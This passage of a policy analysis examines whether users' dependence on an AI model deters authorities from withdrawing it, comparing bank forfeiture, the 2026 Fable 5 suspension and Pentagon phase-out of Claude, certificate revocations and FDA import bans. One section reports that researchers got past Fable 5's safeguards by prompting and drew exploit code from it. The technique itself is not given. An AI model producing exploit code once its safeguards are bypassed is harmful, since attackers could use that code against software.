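- whether the bank had policies designed to prevent it
- whether the bank cooperated fully with investigators
- whether it has since added controls

The remaining factor is how far forfeiture would threaten the local community's interest in having adequate deposit and credit services. This is a fairly sensible test of dependence because it is based on access to services rather than the bank's size. It should give much more protection to the only bank in a remote town than to a large bank with several competitors nearby. The statute does not assign weights to the factors.

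It also protects customers by exempting a successor that acquires the bank in good faith from the forfeiture rules, so a new owner can keep the branches open after the old one has lost the authorities' trust. The same approach could work when an AI developer is unfit but its model is safe.

### The "too big to jail" debate

The hearing requirement appears to have had an unintended effect in the case of HSBC, a British bank that agreed to a $1.92 billion settlement over money-laundering violations in 2012. The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016) reports that the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended asking the bank to plead guilty. George Osborne, the British finance minister, complained to the American authorities that they were treating a British bank unfairly. Senior Justice Department officials then reportedly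 wanted to understand the "collateral consequences" of a conviction. They worried, among other things, that a guilty plea would lead to a hearing on whether HSBC could keep its American charter. The department settled without a conviction.

Critics called the bank "too big to jail". Most of the account comes from *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee about decisions made under a Democratic administration. The committee never officially adopted the report. The criticism extended beyond one party's supporters. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, drew the same conclusion from the report, that Attorney General Eric Holder had overruled his lead prosecutor out of concern for the financial system.

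If the account is right, the mandatory hearing moved the hesitation to an earlier stage. The Comptroller had to hold a hearing after a conviction, but prosecutors could choose not to seek the conviction, or could charge an offence that is not on the statute's list. A law requiring an AI authority to begin revocation after a formal finding of danger might similarly make investigators reluctant to issue that finding.

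TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024 complicates the critics' case. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, TD was the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. It had left about $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years, and three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. It agreed to pay $1.8 billion and to accept an independent monitor. The case shows that the authorities were willing to convict a large bank, but TD kept its charter, so the case provides little evidence about whether they would close one.

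### Partial measures

The authorities could punish TD with almost no effect on its existing depositors, who kept their accounts. The Comptroller's office fined the bank $450 million and limited its growth. Fortune (2024) reports that TD's two American banking subsidiaries cannot exceed $434 billion in assets, their total at the end of September 2024, and that they need permission to open branches or offer new products. The bank could no longer pursue growth by acquisition in the United States, which had been its strategy for much of two decades.

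An AI authority could do something similar by barring a developer from taking on new customers until it corrected its violations. Existing customers would keep their service, and dependence on the model would stop growing during the dispute. Because the measure would disrupt dependent firms so little, the authority could credibly threaten it even against the most widely used model.

Penalizing executives would also spare customers. Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, observes in Fortune's *TD Bank execs presided over rampant money laundering* (2024) that bank executives have largely avoided prison since the financial crisis, even when their banks faced serious criminal liability. The article contrasts TD with Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder received a four-month sentence. Customers' dependence on banks does not easily explain prosecutors' reluctance to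 jail bankers, since a bank can replace its chief executive much faster than its customers can switch banks.

These options give an authority a middle course between shutting a model down and doing nothing. They work well when the developer has broken rules, but a cap on new customers does not make a dangerous model safer for the people already using it. If milder restrictions on the model cannot contain the danger either, the authority still faces all the disruption of a full withdrawal. A developer might also conclude from a long record of partial measures that the authority will never go further.

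### What a developer stands to lose

Even an unlikely withdrawal can worry a developer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer earns $10 billion a year from a model. A 30-day suspension would cost it about $820 million in revenue, before counting the customers who left for good. If the chance of such a suspension was 5%, the developer should be willing to spend around $40 million to avoid it. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 has presumably made developers less confident that the chance is zero.

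An investigation may hurt a company well before any order. In 2023, the year before it pleaded guilty, TD gave up a $13.4 billion deal to buy another American bank because of the investigations. Customers choosing an AI supplier for several years might likewise avoid a developer under investigation, even if they thought its model was unlikely to be withdrawn.

Fear of losing revenue therefore weakens the claim that developers of popular models have little reason to comply, but does not refute it. Complying may cost more than $40 million, for example if it delays a new model by several months. A company that expects a suspension to be ruinous also has a reason to hide evidence of danger or fight the authority in court.

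Contracts may add to the pressure. Some promise that the service will be available for a minimum share of the time and compensate customers if it is not. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include emergency exceptions so that these terms do not push them to restore a dangerous model. They also suggest making some restrictions automatic. In one of their scenarios, the service cuts off everyone except essential users once customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. Nobody then has to weigh the lost revenue before acting, although a badly chosen threshold would interrupt customers needlessly.

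### Why firms may not prepare unless others do

Dependent firms gain nothing from the developer's fears unless those fears prevent the withdrawal. They must each decide whether to keep a substitute ready. In the $2 billion example, suppose a substitute costs each firm $30,000 a year to maintain and test. If the authority withdraws the model, a firm with a substitute loses one day of business instead of ten, which saves it $180,000. The expense is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of withdrawal is more than one in six.

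That chance depends on what the other firms do. Suppose the authority finds a $500 million fault once every five years on average. If at least five firms in six have substitutes, it will withdraw the model when it finds the fault. Each firm then faces a 20% chance of withdrawal a year. Its substitute saves it $36,000 a year on average, which is more than the substitute costs, so the firm has good reason to keep one.

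If hardly any firm has a substitute, the authority will leave the model in service, and a firm that buys a substitute wastes $30,000. Widespread preparation and widespread neglect can both be stable, and no single firm can move the industry from one to the other. If faults appeared only once in ten years, however, a substitute would save just $18,000 a year on average, so neglect would be the only stable outcome, even though the authority would be willing to withdraw the model if the industry were prepared.

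Economists have found the same pattern in models of banking. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) consider two banks that can invest in the same industry or in different ones. If one bank fails, the regulator can sell it to the survivor. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks less well, so the regulator may prefer to rescue them. The banks can foresee this, and may choose the same industry so that if they fail, they fail together. The regulator would like to promise never to rescue a bank, but nobody would believe it would keep that promise if both failed.

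The incentive is stronger for small banks. A large bank gains from being different because it can buy a small bank that fails, but a small bank usually cannot buy a large one and is more likely to be rescued if both are in trouble. By analogy, a small software company might be safer building on the model that everyone else uses than on an obscure one, because the authority will hesitate to withdraw the popular model.

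Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, model banks that must decide how much cash to keep for a crisis. A central bank can help those that run short by cutting interest rates, but the cut affects the entire economy and has a large cost even if few banks need it. The central bank will therefore cut rates only if many banks are in trouble. A bank that takes risks alone gets no help, while a cautious bank among reckless ones gives up profit for nothing. As they write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Under some conditions, the banks' expectations determine the outcome. If they expect the central bank to refuse help, they keep enough cash and never need it to step in. If they expect a rate cut, they keep no cash, and the central bank has little choice but to make the cut.

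Leaving a faulty AI model in service resembles the interest rate cut in that it spares every dependent firm at once. The public bears the same $500 million of harm whether ten firms or 10,000 were unprepared. In Farhi and Tirole's model, breaking up banks would achieve nothing because the problem is the risk that all the banks take together. Replacing one large dependent firm with ten small ones that use the same AI model would not help either. Farhi and Tirole propose requiring banks to hold enough liquid assets in advance, and the closest equivalent for AI would be requiring dependent firms to keep a tested substitute.

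The comparison with banking has limits. Banks take these risks partly because they expect a rescue, whereas most firms probably choose a popular AI model because it is good or cheap. Even for banks, there is little evidence that regulators' leniency causes herding. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research showing that regional American banks followed 24 large ones in lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of the early 1980s. This fits their theory, but the smaller banks might simply have trusted the larger ones' judgment.

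Firms may also prepare because a long outage would disrupt them whatever the authority did. If a substitute saved them $30,000 a year in outage losses alone, they would buy it without any threat of revocation. But a substitute that takes a day to start would not help with an outage of a few hours, and most of the outages described earlier were short.

It is also unclear whether every firm should prepare. In the example, substitutes for all 10,000 firms would cost $300 million a year, while the faults they would let the authority act on cost an average of only $100 million a year. Even if the threat of withdrawal made the developer prevent every such fault, the substitutes would cost three times what they saved. They would be worth buying only if they had other benefits, such as limiting losses when the authority withdraws a far more dangerous model or when an outage lasts for days.

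It may be much cheaper to concentrate on the firms with the most to lose. Farhi and Tirole conclude that if regulation is costly, it should cover only the key institutions that authorities would be most tempted to rescue. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 firms accounted for $1.8 billion of the $2 billion loss. With substitutes at those 500 firms alone, withdrawal would cost $380 million, and the authority would be willing to go ahead. At $30,000 each, the substitutes would cost $15 million a year and reduce average losses by $24 million a year, although large firms would probably pay more than $30,000. The other 9,500 firms would lose about $21,000 each in a withdrawal, too little to justify buying substitutes.

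## Two forced withdrawals of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice forced customers to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. In February it gave the Defense Department, which had used Claude on classified networks for more than a year, six months to remove it. In June it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models that had been on sale for three days, and the company switched them off for everybody. If dependence makes an authority hesitate, the established model should have been harder to withdraw than the new ones. That is roughly what happened, although both cases have other possible explanations.

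### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general sale and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. NDTV reports that the company said it had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for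 all users the same day.

The directive did not itself require a worldwide shutdown, but an API key identifies the account that pays for a request, not the person who typed it. An American software company's account, for example, may be used by its engineers from India or by a bank in Spain that buys its product. Blocking users by location, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States.

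American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises multinational companies, expected the order to rest partly on these "deemed export" provisions, though he had not seen it. He suggested that such companies find out which of their American staff could keep using a model under such an order.

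Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for cutting off everyone: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. With a few weeks' notice, it might have been able to verify nationality and keep some American customers connected. The lack of notice probably made the shutdown much broader than the order required. It is unclear whether the officials who wrote the order expected this.

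### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. A firm that had switched to Fable 5 on the Tuesday could return on the Friday night to the model it had used on the Monday, with the same account and probably the same prompts. Few firms that depend on a model will ever be able to replace it more easily.

Anthropic objected to the recall of Fable 5, a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This figure is the company's own and probably counts everyone who could have used the model, since far fewer people are likely to have built anything on it in three days. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) cites a reported total of more than 300,000 business customers, but that covers all of Anthropic's models.

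Security teams had a stronger complaint, because an older model may have been a poor substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said many of the companies with access were using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. They mainly lost time to fix those flaws before attackers had similar tools. She also warned that broad restrictions on foreigners could split teams that include them, so a narrower shutdown would still have disrupted some American companies.

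On Sunday 14 June, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to lift the ban. Google sells competing models but also offers Claude through its cloud. The executives argued that programmers and security teams needed the models to find and fix flaws, and that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

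The letter came five days after the models went on sale, when hardly any company could yet depend on them. Its signatories objected mainly to a lost opportunity. A regulator should therefore expect organised pressure even when a withdrawal disrupts very little.

Executives abroad were also alarmed. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that teams had lost access overnight, without warning or recourse. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access, and that no alternative was ready. He was talking about Europe's reliance on American AI in general, not about replacing Fable 5. Neither article names a product that stopped working or gives a figure for anyone's losses.

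### How access returned

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write code demonstrating the same exploit.

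Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to Opus 4.8. It also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

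On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. At first, only Anthropic's own services offered it. The company said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible, so firms that bought the model from a cloud host may have waited longer.

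Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had reason to describe the danger as small and the repair as thorough. The two claims are also hard to reconcile. If weaker models already on sale could do everything in the Amazon report, blocking the technique in Fable 5 removed very little danger. In that case, the government may have relented because it reconsidered the evidence, because of the executives' letter or because of Anthropic's promises. If the danger was greater than Anthropic says, the classifier may have been decisive. Birchall raises the possibility that the order had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with foreigners' use of AI.

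The case shows that a developer's size does not necessarily protect its newest model. Anthropic was among the largest AI companies, and the government still gave it less than two hours. But the government acted before many products could depend on Fable 5, just as Microsoft and Meta withdrew Tay and Galactica before many products could depend on them. The case therefore provides little evidence of how the government would treat an established model.

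### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

Claude was much better established at the Pentagon. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. It announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that in early March 2026 it was still the only AI company with models on those networks. The department used Claude mainly to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports.

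The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In a post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic but said the company would continue to serve the department.

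The United States attacked Iran within hours, and military commands used Claude in the operation. Mint's *Trump banned Anthropic*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. It adds that Claude's role in such missions was one reason for the six-month period. This is the most direct evidence from either case that an authority considered dependence when deciding how to withdraw a model.

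The transition also needed Anthropic's cooperation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a priority was to keep troops from losing important tools in the middle of major combat (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). A company that wanted to pressure the government, or could not afford to keep serving a departing customer, might have ended the service much sooner.

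The ban narrowed when the Pentagon formalized it on 5 March. Amodei said the notice applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Hegseth's original wording could have forced the big cloud companies to choose between the military and Anthropic, which would have affected many customers with no connection to defense.

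### Exemptions for critical missions

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an internal memo on 6 March that gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors had to certify by the same deadline that they had stopped using the products on defense work. Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense.

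Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. An exemption could extend beyond the six months, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026).

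This test nearly defines dependence on a critical function, because its criteria are how important the work is and whether anything else could do it. A regulator could use much the same wording for hospitals or power companies. However, a unit that preferred Claude had an obvious reason to say that no alternative was adequate.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a flurry of exemption requests because few suppliers could easily prove that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many exemptions it granted, so it is unclear whether the memo limited them to a few operations or allowed widespread delay.

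### Resistance and recertification

Some staff and contractors did not want to give up Claude. Reuters interviewed several of them, mostly anonymously, for a story that Air Force Times carried. One contractor called Claude the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were replacing Claude slowly because they were still using it to build automated workflows. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. An official said some staff were already doing such searches by hand in Excel.

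The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between switching quickly to another company's model and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it later. These are examples of users preparing less because they expect the authority to relent, and they come from inside the government, where an order should be easiest to enforce.

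The sources disagreed about how long replacement would take:

- A source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, told Scientific American that it was simple to remove one model and install another.
- One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems for military use could take months.
- Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security is a government contractor, said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one.

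These estimates can all be right, because they cover different parts of the job. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. According to one of Reuters' sources, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would miss the different mistakes its replacement made.

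Some organisations moved much faster. Lockheed Martin, a large weapons manufacturer, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any of its work. This was its own assessment, and it had a strong incentive to reassure its biggest customer. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps told the defense publication Janes on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven. Some defense technology companies also dropped Claude soon after the announcement, while the military kept using it until a replacement was ready.

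The department as a whole was still looking for that replacement in June. Signing a contract with a new supplier took far less time than putting its model to work. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI had announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. But more than three months later, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems.

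### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that the department had moved about 90% of its work to other models. He didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. He expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". He also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic.

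The courts never stopped the phase-out, though they may have encouraged people to wait. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California ruled for the company on one designation on 27 August, just as the six months ran out. A week later the Pentagon confirmed that its ban remained in place (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November.

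In early October a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". This was a little over seven months after Trump's order and about five weeks after the deadline. The department did not explain the delay.

People familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account from Michael's. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's report, says that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence in the week before the announcement. The model was reportedly also supporting operations against Iran. The sources described Claude as part of Maven, which sent satellite and drone data to Claude and other language models. Kahn told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven.

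The two accounts may be compatible. Michael was talking about Maven, while the BBC's sources were partly talking about the whole department, including the tenth of the work he said had not yet moved. Palantir could also have made another model the default in Maven while some users kept access to Claude. If neither explanation is right, one side is mistaken or misleading. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing the military could manage without it. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and their motives are unknown.

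Palantir seems to have replaced Claude in one of its most deeply embedded uses within perhaps four or five months if Maven moved months before September, or seven if Claude stayed in Maven until the end of that month. Both figures are well below the longest estimate of 12 to 18 months, which suggests that the estimate was too pessimistic or that the department shortened its usual approval process under pressure.

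Officials and suppliers say that the change did no harm. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that the change had not hampered operations. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Neither man is neutral, and neither offered measurements. The complaints Reuters collected cannot settle the matter either, because they came from early in the transition, before users had seen the newer models.

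It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude altogether. Asked about this on CNBC on 20 November, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts an account of the interview. This is narrower than the spokesperson's October statement. He may have been speaking loosely, or some uses may have continued.

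### Comparing the two cases

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | Three days | More than a year on classified networks |
| Notice | About 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Six months, with exemptions for critical missions |
| Who had to stop | Every customer, worldwide | The Pentagon, and contractors on their defense work |
| Substitutes at the start | Older Claude models on the same account; competitors' models | No other company's model in use on classified networks |
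| Outcome | Service restored after 19 days | Declared end after just over seven months, about five weeks late |

The government gave far more notice where users depended more on the model, as expected if dependence makes a model harder to revoke. But the cases also differed in who would face the disruption. The June shutdown disrupted Anthropic's customers, whereas much of the disruption from abruptly ending the Pentagon's use of Claude would have fallen on the Pentagon itself, in the middle of a war. An authority might well give itself six months and everyone else 90 minutes, even if both depended equally on the model.

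The reasons for the two orders differed too. In June the government apparently believed it had found an urgent security problem. The February order followed a dispute over contract terms, and the military kept using Claude in combat, which suggests it saw no immediate danger in doing so. An authority that found a serious fault in an established model would have to weigh the urgency of the fault against users' dependence on the model, and neither case shows which would prevail.

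The missed deadline is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Rebuilding software, waiting for certification, fighting a war and hoping for a settlement would all have slowed the work, and they all happened at once. It is also unclear why the work finished when it did. The appeals court removed one reason to delay shortly before the Pentagon declared that it had finished, but Michael had already promised to finish that month. The case does show that an authority can remove a model despite heavy dependence on it when the authority controls the users, the developer keeps the service running and competitors are eager to replace it.

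It is harder to tell whether dependence made Anthropic less willing to comply in the first place, because three explanations fit what the company did. It refused the Pentagon's terms when no other model was running on the classified networks, so it may have doubted that the department could carry out its threat. It said it was defending its principles. It also had less to lose than the size of the contract might suggest, because by its own count more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the week after the ban.

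Civilian agencies that delayed removing Claude seem to have lost little by waiting. Trump's February order covered the whole federal government, but the California ruling went against the broader restrictions. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports Anthropic's unverified claim that federal civilian agencies' use of Claude had grown about twentyfold in a year. Under an agreement announced on 27 October, a civilian agency that had put off removing Claude in the spring could buy more of it at a 40% discount.

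## How dependents delayed withdrawals of web certificates and medicines

The two Claude cases are too few and too unusual to show how dependence normally affects a withdrawal, but website certificates and medicines have a longer record. Issuers must withdraw faulty certificates within days, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ban imports from factories that fail inspection. In both fields, the needs of people who rely on the product have repeatedly led to delays or exemptions.

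### Certificates and the 24-hour rule

A website certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and then encrypt the connection. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. Browser companies such as Google, Apple and Mozilla decide which authorities their browsers trust. When a browser doesn't trust a site's certificate, it shows visitors a full-page warning instead of the site.

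An issuer that finds a fault in a web certificate must revoke it, which means declaring it invalid, and the site then needs a new one. No public authority takes part. Issuers and browser companies set the deadlines by vote in the CA/Browser Forum. Until 2018, any of 15 listed faults required revocation within 24 hours. The forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) kept that deadline for the most serious faults and allowed five days for many others, because the old rule could cause "undue harm" to customers who could not replace a certificate in time. The deadlines are the same however many certificates are faulty.

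### DigiCert's five-day extension

In July 2024 DigiCert, a large American issuer, discovered that it had been doing some of its checks incorrectly since 2019. Customers could prove they controlled an address by adding a record containing a random code to the address's entry in the internet's directory. In some cases the code had to start with an underscore so that it could never match a real address, but DigiCert had left the underscore out. DigiCert (2024) said that the chance of a match was practically negligible but that the 24-hour rule still applied, and told customers, "No extensions or delays are permitted."

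The mistake affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. DigiCert emailed the customers late on 29 July. Some took the email for a scam, and many did not see it in time. The next day Alegeus, a company that runs benefits websites for American employers, sued DigiCert for breach of contract in Utah. Alegeus won a court order postponing the revocation by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*.

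A judge considering this kind of temporary restraining order weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, and that a week's delay would harm nobody. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the forum's members, objects that customers who obtain a certificate have to accept that it can be revoked immediately, and that the court had not seen all the contract documents. It urges the industry to explain to judges how revocation protects the public, and suggests publishing the names of customers who go to court.

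The order protected only Alegeus, but 51 minutes after receiving it DigiCert decided to delay revocations by up to five days. The order was probably not the only reason, because the company's own incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), says DigiCert had already spent hours discussing the danger to critical infrastructure with customers and browser companies. Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions and had left the decision to DigiCert. However, it agreed that customers were facing real difficulties and said it would not punish DigiCert for this delay alone.

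DigiCert hoped to save the extra time for customers in exceptional circumstances. It had refused every request until then, so it had no record of who they were. Claims arrived faster than its staff could review them, and on 1 August it gave up and extended the deadline to 3 August for everyone still working on replacements. It thought most of these customers probably did not qualify. It revoked all 83,267 certificates on 3 August, apparently including those of Alegeus, whose court order could have lasted longer.

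An authority withdrawing an AI model would have the same trouble if it offered exemptions for critical functions without identifying them first. The Pentagon had six months to sort out its exemptions for Claude, while DigiCert had a few hours. One participant in the discussion of Rowley's report concluded that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it would also have broken thousands of websites over a fault with almost no practical risk. The low risk also limits what the case can show, because DigiCert might have been much less patient if criminals had been using the certificates to impersonate banks.

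### How browsers stopped trusting Symantec and Entrust

A browser company can also stop trusting an issuer altogether, much as an authority might bar an unfit AI developer. Böck (2017), in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, reported that Symantec, then a major issuer, had issued several certificates for addresses whose owners had not requested them. Google proposed to begin rejecting Symantec's certificates in August 2017, but later chose a slower timetable to limit the disruption. In September 2017, Google (2017) published a schedule under which Chrome would reject the oldest certificates in April 2018 and the rest around 23 October 2018. DigiCert took over Symantec's customers in December 2017 and offered them free replacements.

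Many sites still missed the deadline. In October 2018 Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* said that their operators were apparently unaware of the change or waiting until the last moment. Mozilla said that well over 1% of the million most popular sites were affected and postponed the change in Firefox until at least December, according to The Media Trust's *Mozilla delays distrust of Symantec TLS certificates, Google doesn't*. The Register (2018) thought that figure was high, because a security researcher had counted only 1,139 affected sites the month before.

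By either count, Mozilla delayed because of a small minority of sites that had ignored a year's notice and an offer of free replacement certificates. Google faced the same unprepared sites and kept to its date, so dependence did not make a delay unavoidable.

Google used a gentler method for Entrust, another issuer. Chrome would block only the certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. Older ones would work until they expired, and a site could get a new one from Entrust shortly before the cutoff. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) described six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve at Entrust. Many of the failures were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), so DigiCert had a recent example of what could happen to an issuer that let its customers delay revocation too often.

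Leaving the existing certificates in use spared every site a sudden failure. Google could do this because its complaint was about Entrust's conduct, and it did not consider those certificates too dangerous to keep. An AI authority could similarly let an unfit developer's existing customers keep their access. However, certificates expire, so each of Entrust's customers would have to leave eventually, even if Google made no further decision. Access to an AI model usually has no expiry date unless a contract or regulator sets one.

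### Automatic replacement and shorter lifetimes

The industry has since tried to make replacing certificates routine. Software can already request and install them automatically, and DigiCert said the delay happened mainly because its customers did not use such software. But Rowley also reports that some customers who did use it could not replace their certificates within 24 hours. The software normally acts when a certificate is close to expiring, so it may not react to an unexpected revocation. A newer feature called ARI lets it check with the issuer whether to renew early. DigiCert did not support ARI at the time but promised to add it by December 2024.

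Issuers must now prepare for mass revocations too. Wilson (2025) proposed in *Discussion Period* that each issuer keep a plan for revoking a large share of its certificates quickly and test the plan every year. Mozilla already required this. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), 29 issuers voted for the proposal, none voted against and Entrust abstained. The value of the plans depends on how realistic the tests are. In *MRSP 3.0*, an earlier discussion of Mozilla's rules, one issuer objected to revoking working certificates as a drill because its contracts did not provide for it. A drill that revokes no working certificates can test the issuer's records and emails, but not whether customers could cope with a real revocation.

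The forum also voted to shorten certificates' lifetimes, by 25 issuers to none, with five abstaining. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and later to 47, according to Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate services. A company can replace a certificate by hand twice a year, but it has a strong reason to automate if it must do so eight times a year. Shorter lifetimes also make revocation less important, because a faulty certificate will soon expire anyway. The rules already exempt the shortest-lived certificates from compulsory revocation (*Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*).

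Frequent, automated replacement probably makes withdrawal easier, but the evidence is limited. The votes show only that the industry accepted these measures. Rowley's report does not compare how quickly customers with and without automation replaced their certificates. DigiCert also had an interest in emphasising its customers' failings, because it had lost time itself. It took about 20 hours to notify customers after first reporting the mistake publicly, partly because the only team with access to the necessary data was not readily available.

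Even if the reforms work well for certificates, they may do much less for AI models. A site can get a new certificate from any trusted issuer without its visitors noticing a difference, but a replacement model may mishandle prompts written for the old one, as Tursio found, so somebody has to check its work. Software can make the switch more easily than it can judge whether the new model is good enough. Practice alone may not help much either, judging by the repeated late migrations in Kim's study.

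### Medicines from banned factories

When a foreign factory fails an FDA inspection badly enough, the agency can ban its products from the United States. In June 2025, ProPublica reported that the FDA had exempted drugs from more than 20 banned factories over a dozen years, nearly all of them in India, because it feared shortages. In August, ProPublica counted more than 150 exempted drugs and ingredients since 2013. It counted a drug once for each factory that made it and counted tablets and injections separately, so the number of distinct medicines is smaller.

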